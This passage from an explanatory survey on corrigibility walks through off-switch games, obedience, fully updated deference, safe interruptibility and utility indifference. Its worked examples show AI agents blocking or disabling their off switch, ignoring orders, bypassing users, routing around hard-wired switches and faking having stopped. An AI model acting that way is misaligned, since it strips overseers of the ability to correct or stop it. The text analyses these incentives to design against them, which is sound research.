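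A short planning horizon doesn't remove influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait works best for a system that looks only one step ahead, while a longer horizon reveals the loss of trust that follows. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, all the manipulation described above arose in conversations of one or two steps. They also tried up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was so unstable that this result is weak evidence about what better methods would produce. A short horizon also limits useful planning, since a tutor that plans one exercise at a time can't prepare a pupil for an exam.

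### Steering preference change openly

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence is unavoidable and often good, as in education, and that designers should state which kinds they allow. Their system still tries to increase the person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it may not create much conflict between her layers of preference, for example between a craving and a long-term plan.
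- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she should have little to regret.
- **Bounded influence:** it may move her preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it may not increase her factual errors about matters that shape what she wants.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

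This goes further than the eight objectives because it covers how a change comes about. If the conspiracy theories are false, epistemic integrity rules out converting Bob, even if he would be pleased afterwards. It doesn't rule out nudging Diana, because the nudge leaves her with no false belief. The constraints also make up for one another's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement alone would allow Bob's conversion, because he would already be a believer when he looked back on it.

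The trouble starts when someone has to put numbers in. Bounded influence measures the gap

Δ_t = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] ),

the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀. Each gap must stay below one limit and the sum of all the gaps below another. A lasting change therefore uses up some of the allowance at every step. If a reading tutor gives a child a permanent love of books, the sum eventually exceeds any fixed limit, unless the baseline would have done the same. And because the formula compares averages, a feed that was equally likely to push someone towards either political extreme could register no influence at all.

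Kanwal and Tran do not settle the distance, the limits or the baseline. They suggest little or no intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they concede that no intervention is the wrong baseline for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction. Whoever sets these three things largely decides which changes count as improvement. The framework is a sketch with no experiments, so its main contribution so far is to make those choices explicit.

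### Agreed norms in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the other answers' shared assumption that alignment should start from preferences. It argues that difficulties such as preference change, combining many people's preferences, and dealing with antisocial ones call for an approach that doesn't treat preferences as basic. It proposes that a system follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects negotiate and agree on.

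The best argument for this comes from Bob and Diana. Their payoffs are identical, so no formula over the rewards can be used to distinguish their cases, but their machines have different jobs, and a norm can take that into account. People hire a trainer to push them when they don't feel like it, and they don't expect a news feed to change their view of the world. A norm such as "report a failed booking" also applies whatever the traveller wants that day, so she doesn't lose its protection by becoming easier to please. And a norm doesn't have to settle which of a person's selves is the real one. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for fast food, then later asks for a burger. People could agree in advance on how such promises work, perhaps with a day's delay before she can cancel one.

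The need for agreement is also the weak point, because people would have to negotiate the norms while the same systems may already be shaping their opinions. A whole society would then face the question of whose judgement counts. Norms also go out of date as preferences change, and a machine that enforced last decade's standards would lock them in for everyone. Someone also has to apply the norms to particular cases. Williams and colleagues tried a filter that judged conversations against written principles, and it was not clearly better than a plain instruction to look for harm. This is a weak test of norms that people have actually agreed on, because the model was small and researchers had chosen the principles. It does suggest that writing a rule against manipulation is easier than recognising manipulation in an ordinary remark, such as one about the weather.

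## Keeping people able to correct and stop the machine

The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues trained its policy on the reward model's predictions, plus a bonus for varied behaviour. Neither the predictions nor the bonus depended on whether raters could still judge clips, change the reward model or end the run. People stayed in charge because they ran the software, and because an agent playing Pong had no action that could affect them or their computer.

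A household robot does have such actions. Under the earlier hand-written reward, it earns one point per toy and loses 0.01 for each second. Suppose ten toys are still on the floor, and there is a 10% chance that the owner will switch the robot off before it picks up any of them. That chance reduces its reward by one point on average. If the robot spends five seconds pushing a chair in front of the switch, it loses only 0.05 points, so training favours blocking the switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so the robot doesn't need an instinct for survival to do this.

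### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone. Their model is a very small assistance game. The robot is considering one action, whose value to the person, U, is known only to her. It has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the person, for a reward of U;
- switch itself off, for a reward of 0;
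- tell her what it plans to do and wait, so that she either allows the action or switches it off.

Suppose the robot is about to throw away a heap of papers. Throwing them away is worth +10 to the owner if she has finished with them and −12 if they belong to her unfinished tax return. The robot estimates a 0.6 probability that she has finished with them.

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the decision to her, even though it shares her reward and assigns a 60% probability to the action being good.

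Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 12 × p = 6 − 10.8p,

which is more than 1.2 as long as p is below about 0.44. If the robot becomes 99% sure that she has finished with the papers, acting at once is worth 9.78 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.02p. Waiting now wins only if p is below about 0.012.

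| Choice | Robot 60% sure | Robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Act at once | 1.2 | 9.78 |
| Wait for someone who never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
| Wait for someone who errs 5% of the time | 5.46 | 9.40 |
| Wait for someone who decides by tossing a coin | 0.6 | 4.89 |

An owner who is wrong one time in twenty is therefore worth consulting when the robot is 60% sure, but not when it is 99% sure. She is equally reliable in both cases, but her judgement is likely to help less in the second because there is less harm for her to prevent.

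In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π_H(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs and π_H(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if she always decides correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof resembles the standard argument that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker. Her decision tells the robot whether U is above or below zero.

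This only works if her decision depends on U. The coin-tosser in the table halves the value of acting, with no benefit in return. A robot that treats its owner's button presses as random therefore never gains by leaving the switch working.

For a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake, the paper assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive then splits into two terms:

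Δ = σ² · E[π_H′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

π_H′ is the slope of π_H, so the first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decision responds strongly to the action's true value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is what this would cost if she did so at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a small first term, since it is fairly sure that it should drive safely and the toddler can't judge its driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

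Making every robot very unsure would strengthen the incentive but make the robots less useful. In a version of the game where the robot also gets a noisy hint about what a customer wants, it was most valuable to her when it was exactly as unsure as the evidence warranted. With more uncertainty it deferred more and did less good, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell later made the link between uncertainty and supervision one of the main arguments of his thesis.

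The game ends after one decision and assumes that waiting itself has no downside. If the robot is 99% sure and its owner never errs, waiting gains only 0.12, so even slight annoyance at being asked could outweigh that gain.

### What obedience costs

A robot could avoid all these calculations by doing whatever it is told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out what its owner would lose if it did. In the paper's model, the owner gives an order at each step, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The robot learns about her goal only from her orders.

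Suppose a person tells a robot each morning which of two ways to tidy, and she picks the better one 80% of the time. After enough mornings, the robot can learn what she wants and always choose the better way. If the better way is worth 1 unit more to her, this gains her 0.2 units a day on average, but the robot must disobey her on one morning in five. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never errs.

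In simulations with ten possible actions per step, the robot grew less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best one. A more erratic person could eventually gain more from this disobedience, but the robot took longer to learn her goal because her orders were less informative.

These results assume that the robot has the right list of possible goals. Suppose it can put away none, half or all of the toys, and it believes that the person's reward depends only on how many it puts away, with each toy counting equally. Unless toys count for nothing, the best choice is then all or none. If she orders it to put away half because a child is playing with the rest, no goal on its list makes that order the best one, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and ignores it.

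Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models left out things people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary but still eventually learned what to do. A designer who isn't sure whether noise matters to the owner should therefore include it in the robot's model.

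How the robot learns also matters. One method picks whichever goal would make the orders so far most likely. A robot using it obeys a person's first order whenever any goal on its list would make that order best, and no other method in the comparison is more likely to obey a first order. The robot can use this to test whether its list is missing something. It obeys the first ten orders, for example, and checks whether the goal it would infer from each order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. If it often wouldn't, something is probably missing, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, this test helped robots with missing features and did not harm those with none missing. The paper recommends robots that eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that err towards obedience while their models of people are unreliable.

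### When the machine's picture of the goal is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people most need an off switch when something in the machine is broken, and a broken machine may have no incentive to let them use it.

His example is a robot with a risky job and a safe job. The safe job is worth 1. The risky job is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which, so it is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 90% chance that the programmers have given the robot this formula and a 10% chance that they have made a sign error and given it 2 + 52θ, which values the risky job at either 2 or 54.

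The faulty robot always takes the risky job. Its owner can order it to do the safe one, but an order can only change the probabilities that the robot gives to θ = 0 and θ = 1, and the robot rates the risky job higher in both cases. A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the owner then loses 50, an average loss of 2.5. Since no other case is worth more than 2, she expects to lose whatever she does.

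Adding an off switch that the robot can choose to ignore changes nothing, for the same reason. The robot treats the order to stop as evidence about θ and carries on, because its remaining uncertainty doesn't cover the error.

The proofs in the off-switch game don't cover this robot, because they assume that the robot's beliefs are sound. Carey argues that those proofs apply only if a machine is uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over every possible world and goal is intractable. Engineers will use approximations, and some of these will contain errors. Carey also gives Milli and colleagues' test as an example of a partial repair, since a system protected against some errors in its model may still ignore people when the model has others.

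He chose his numbers to make the point, so they don't show how often a real programming error would have this effect. Many errors would leave the robot confused rather than confidently destructive. But the argument holds even if destructive errors are rare, because a switch should work when they occur.

### When nothing is left to learn

Even a robot without bugs may stop deferring once it has learned enough. MIRI, the organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised this as the *problem of fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an exchange about it between MIRI and CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games originated.

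In the papers example, when the robot is 60% sure that its owner has finished with them and she errs 5% of the time, waiting for her is worth 5.46. If the robot could watch her for a day and find out for certain, it could throw the papers away only if she has finished with them, which is worth 6. But if her switch still works, she will wrongly stop the robot in 5% of the cases where the action is good, and the value falls to 5.7. The robot therefore gains 0.3 by disabling the switch before it learns.

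Even while it is still uncertain, the robot has a reason to keep its owner from interfering if it can foresee that it will later know better than she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, because the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal. They write that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

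A designer can't easily close this gap by making the goal unlearnable. The robot defers to its owner because her choices carry information about what she wants, and it can learn from any such information. If her choices carried none, the robot would have no reason to defer to her.

A reasonable reply is that the robot's fading deference is only a symptom of a wrong list of goals, as in Carey's example. If the list includes the right goal and the robot's reasoning is sound, then what it learns is true. A robot that knows the owner has finished with her papers does what she wants by throwing them away, and she is better off by her own standards.

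An off switch, though, is meant to guard against relying on the machine to be right. In a caricature from Astral Codex Ten, an AI sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. It is uncertain about human preferences and has every reason to ask about them, but no answer about colour will make it stop. Once it has settled on blue, it has no reason to keep asking.

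The disagreement is mostly about whether designers can write down a set of possible goals that contains the right one. People who think they can will see fading deference as a sign that the machine has learned its job, while those who doubt it will want the machine to stay correctable even when it is no longer uncertain about the goal. The doubters have the stronger case for now, since nobody has written such a set for ordinary human life. Uncertainty could still be useful for a while if machines have a great deal left to learn, because it gives them a reason to ask questions.

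### When the machine and the person know different things

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the shared reward and a perfectly rational person. It finds that the machine can still bypass her even when the two follow the best possible joint strategy.

In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant doesn't, but it knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

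| User's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, saying yes gets her −1 on average, so she says no. On version 2.0, it gets her +2 on average, so she says yes. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

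They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running the legacy code yields +3 or −1. When the assistant asks, the user knows that the code is modern, so she allows it on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies has as high an average.

Asking is a signal here, and it can carry information only if the assistant sometimes doesn't ask. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would know everything it knew and could make every decision at no loss. More generally, the paper proves that when one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make the decisions at no loss, so a machine can always defer to a better-informed person but never needs to defer to a less-informed one.

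It would be natural to expect that giving people more information always makes the machine defer more. A variant of the game shows otherwise. There are now three versions of the operating system, and the code is of type A or type B:

| User's system | Running type A | Running type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the user can see only the first digit of the version, the best assistant always asks, which gives an average of 1. When she can see the full version number, the best assistant runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. This raises the average to about 1.33, while always asking would now give about 1.17. The extra digit lets her make a finer decision about type B, but only if she knows she is deciding about type B.

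Garber and colleagues also prove that telling the machine less can make it defer less, and that giving it one more message it can send can take it from always asking to hardly ever asking. The odd effects on deference persist even when the user infers nothing from being asked. Giving such a user more information can also lower the average reward, so a machine that controlled what she saw might gain by showing her less, which is worrying in a system people are supposed to be able to inspect.

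In these games, the assistant acts alone because that gives the user a better payoff, and the payoffs are assumed to be correct. If the assistant has misjudged what a deleted file is worth to her, she has no chance to object when it deletes the file without asking. Lang and colleagues' installation assistant hid its errors because the reward it trained on was wrong, but Garber's assistant can bypass its user even when its reward is correct.

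Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reach a compatible result with a different argument. They call a system *shutdown aligned* if it never keeps running when an attentive person would have told it to stop. They prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned under conditions that include the person not asking for a shutdown when none is needed, and the machine knowing whatever she has observed. Neither condition would hold for long in most homes or offices.

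### Learning methods that ignore interruptions

If a machine's deference can't rest on what it believes about its owner's goal, designers can try to train it in a way that makes it accept correction. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes two such approaches from the one based on uncertainty. Designers can make the machine *indifferent* to being stopped, or *ignorant*, meaning that it plans as if nobody will ever stop it.

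Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on *safe interruptibility* deals with a robot that people stop repeatedly while it is still learning. Suppose the robot can tidy the hall, which is worth 8, or the bedroom, which is worth 6. The owner often takes phone calls in the hall, and half the time she pauses the robot there before it can start. If the robot values each room by what actually happened after it went in, the hall averages 4. It will then learn to avoid interruptions by tidying the bedroom, where nobody stops it, even though no one has taught it to avoid them.

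Some learning methods don't have this problem. In *Q-learning*, the robot updates the value of entering the hall according to

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state it reached, and the maximum runs over everything it could do there. It uses the best available next action even if its owner made it do something else. Entering the hall therefore keeps a value close to 8, however often she pauses the robot, provided that it sometimes gets to finish and learn what tidying there is worth.

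As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the general result, methods of this type still learn the policy that would be best for the given reward without interruptions, provided there are limits on how often the interruptions occur. They regard it as complementary to their own work. In the off-switch game, the robot learns something about its goal when the owner reaches for the button, whereas under safe interruptibility it learns nothing from this and so has no reason to avoid being stopped. But a robot whose reward ignores vases will also go back to breaking them as soon as the interruption ends, so people have to correct the reward separately.

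### Paying the machine to stop

The indifference approach changes the machine's reward instead. The designer adds a reward for shutting down equal to what the machine would have expected to receive by carrying on, so it has nothing to gain or lose from someone pressing the shutdown button.

Carey tries this and several cruder repairs on his robot with the sign error. The simplest is to hard-wire the switch, so that the robot stops when told to, whatever it believes. The owner orders the safe job first. If the robot is working properly, it obeys and earns a reward of 1. If it is faulty, it heads for the risky job, she tells it to stop, and the reward is 0. The average reward is 0.9, whereas every strategy without the hard-wired switch averaged less than zero.

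The gain disappears if the robot can reach the risky job by a route on which the switch doesn't work. The faulty robot takes that route because it would otherwise have to obey the switch. A large reward for shutting down removes the incentive to avoid the switch, but then even the sound robot shuts down at the first opportunity and does no work, so the average is 0.

Indifference helps only if the other route has some disadvantage for the robot. Even a small one keeps the robot on the main route, where it stops when told, and the average returns to 0.9. If the other route brings even a tiny benefit, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else, it goes around and the owner loses again. Giving it the same reward for both routes would leave it with no preference, so its behavior would be undefined. The designer could tell it to follow the person whenever it is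 indifferent, but it would then be indifferent at every point where it could be stopped, and it would never decide anything for itself.

These failures correspond to four requirements for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent the press, should not try to cause it, and should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Carey shows that a value-learning system with an incorrect reward function can violate each requirement once designers apply the usual patches.

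He concludes from the comparison that a stopping mechanism should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small component that engineers can check, rather than on the machine's whole set of beliefs and its reward function. The hard-wired switch comes close to this, but the machine must still be unable to work around it, which gets harder to guarantee as the machine becomes more capable.

### Steering the machine with one action

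Shutting a robot down is one way to correct it, but more often its owner wants it to stop doing one thing and do another. A robot that is too sure of its owner's goal can make even this milder correction impossible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how this can happen in a game with four toy blocks.

A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. If she wants the first shape, her next block is useful only at the side. If she wants the second, she could put it at the side or on top, since that shape needs blocks in both places. The robot assumes she builds as if alone.

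Suppose the robot starts out 25% sure that she wants the first shape. She puts her block at the side. A person who wanted the first shape would always do that, and one who wanted the second would do it half the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

This is still below a half, so the robot completes the second shape. If she puts the block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape. Whatever she does, it builds the wrong thing. This happens whenever the robot starts out less than one-third sure of the right goal, and assuming a more rational person doesn't help.

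The solution is for the robot to assume that she wants to be understood. Someone who wanted the second shape would do better to put her block on top, because only that shape needs a block there. The robot can therefore infer that a block at the side means the first shape, so one move is enough to correct its belief about her goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of games, where each goal can be matched with an action that identifies it, a single round of this reasoning gives the best policies for the whole game. The robot doesn't need the computationally demanding planning that assistance games usually require, and the person can get it to pursue any goal on its list, whatever it believed at the start. They tested the method in the block-building game.

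The obvious worry is that the person may not be trying to teach the robot. Malik and colleagues, using a kitchen task, and Chan, using bandits, both showed how much worse a robot can do when its model of the human is wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot which reads meaning into its owner's actions is easier to steer even when she didn't mean to communicate anything, since it responds more strongly to what she does. That is true, but it also makes the robot easy to steer by accident. In their setup, she can correct the robot only towards a goal it already considers possible, so she has no way to tell it "neither of these".

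### What this means for language models

A language assistant trained by RLHF doesn't normally keep an explicit list of possible goals with a probability for each, so the theorems about uncertainty don't directly predict how it will behave. Learning its reward model from people doesn't by itself make it accept correction either. If raters never judge how it responds to being told to stop, their comparisons contain little information about stopping, and its response depends on how its training happens to generalise.

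Developers can add such cases to the training data and reward answers that accept correction. Raters then judge whether the assistant appears willing to be corrected, and their judgement has the limits described earlier. An assistant could learn to say that it has stopped whether or not it has, much as the installation assistant learned to produce a clean log. To check that it has stopped, a developer needs a record that the assistant didn't write.

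Another option is to add a layer of oversight around the trained model without changing the model itself. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) give conditions under which letting a machine act more independently cannot leave the person worse off. They also report fewer safety violations when two language models learned when to ask for oversight and when to provide it.

### Obeying is only part of being stoppable

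A machine can obey every order to stop and still be out of control if it keeps people from giving the order. Carey and Everitt's definition, *shutdown instructability*, therefore requires more than obedience. It also requires that people actually give the order whenever carrying on would do more harm than good on average, and that shutting down never does harm itself. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) compares this with its own weaker definition, which requires only that a system shut down eventually. Unlike shutdown instructability, the weaker definition allows a system to resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to stop it, as long as it shuts down later.

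For the tidying robot, the first condition means that the owner has to find out about the toys under the sofa. If the robot hides them, she will have no reason to press the switch on its back, even if the switch works perfectly. The second means that it has to be safe to stop the robot halfway up the stairs with the vase in its gripper. Engineers have to arrange this in advance, perhaps by having the robot put down whatever it is holding before it powers off.

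Software needs similar preparation. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because it had kept the previous version, and it did not need the model's cooperation. If a more capable system could act on the servers where it runs, withdrawing it would depend partly on its own behaviour. This is why the incentives in these small games matter even while developers still control whether a system runs.
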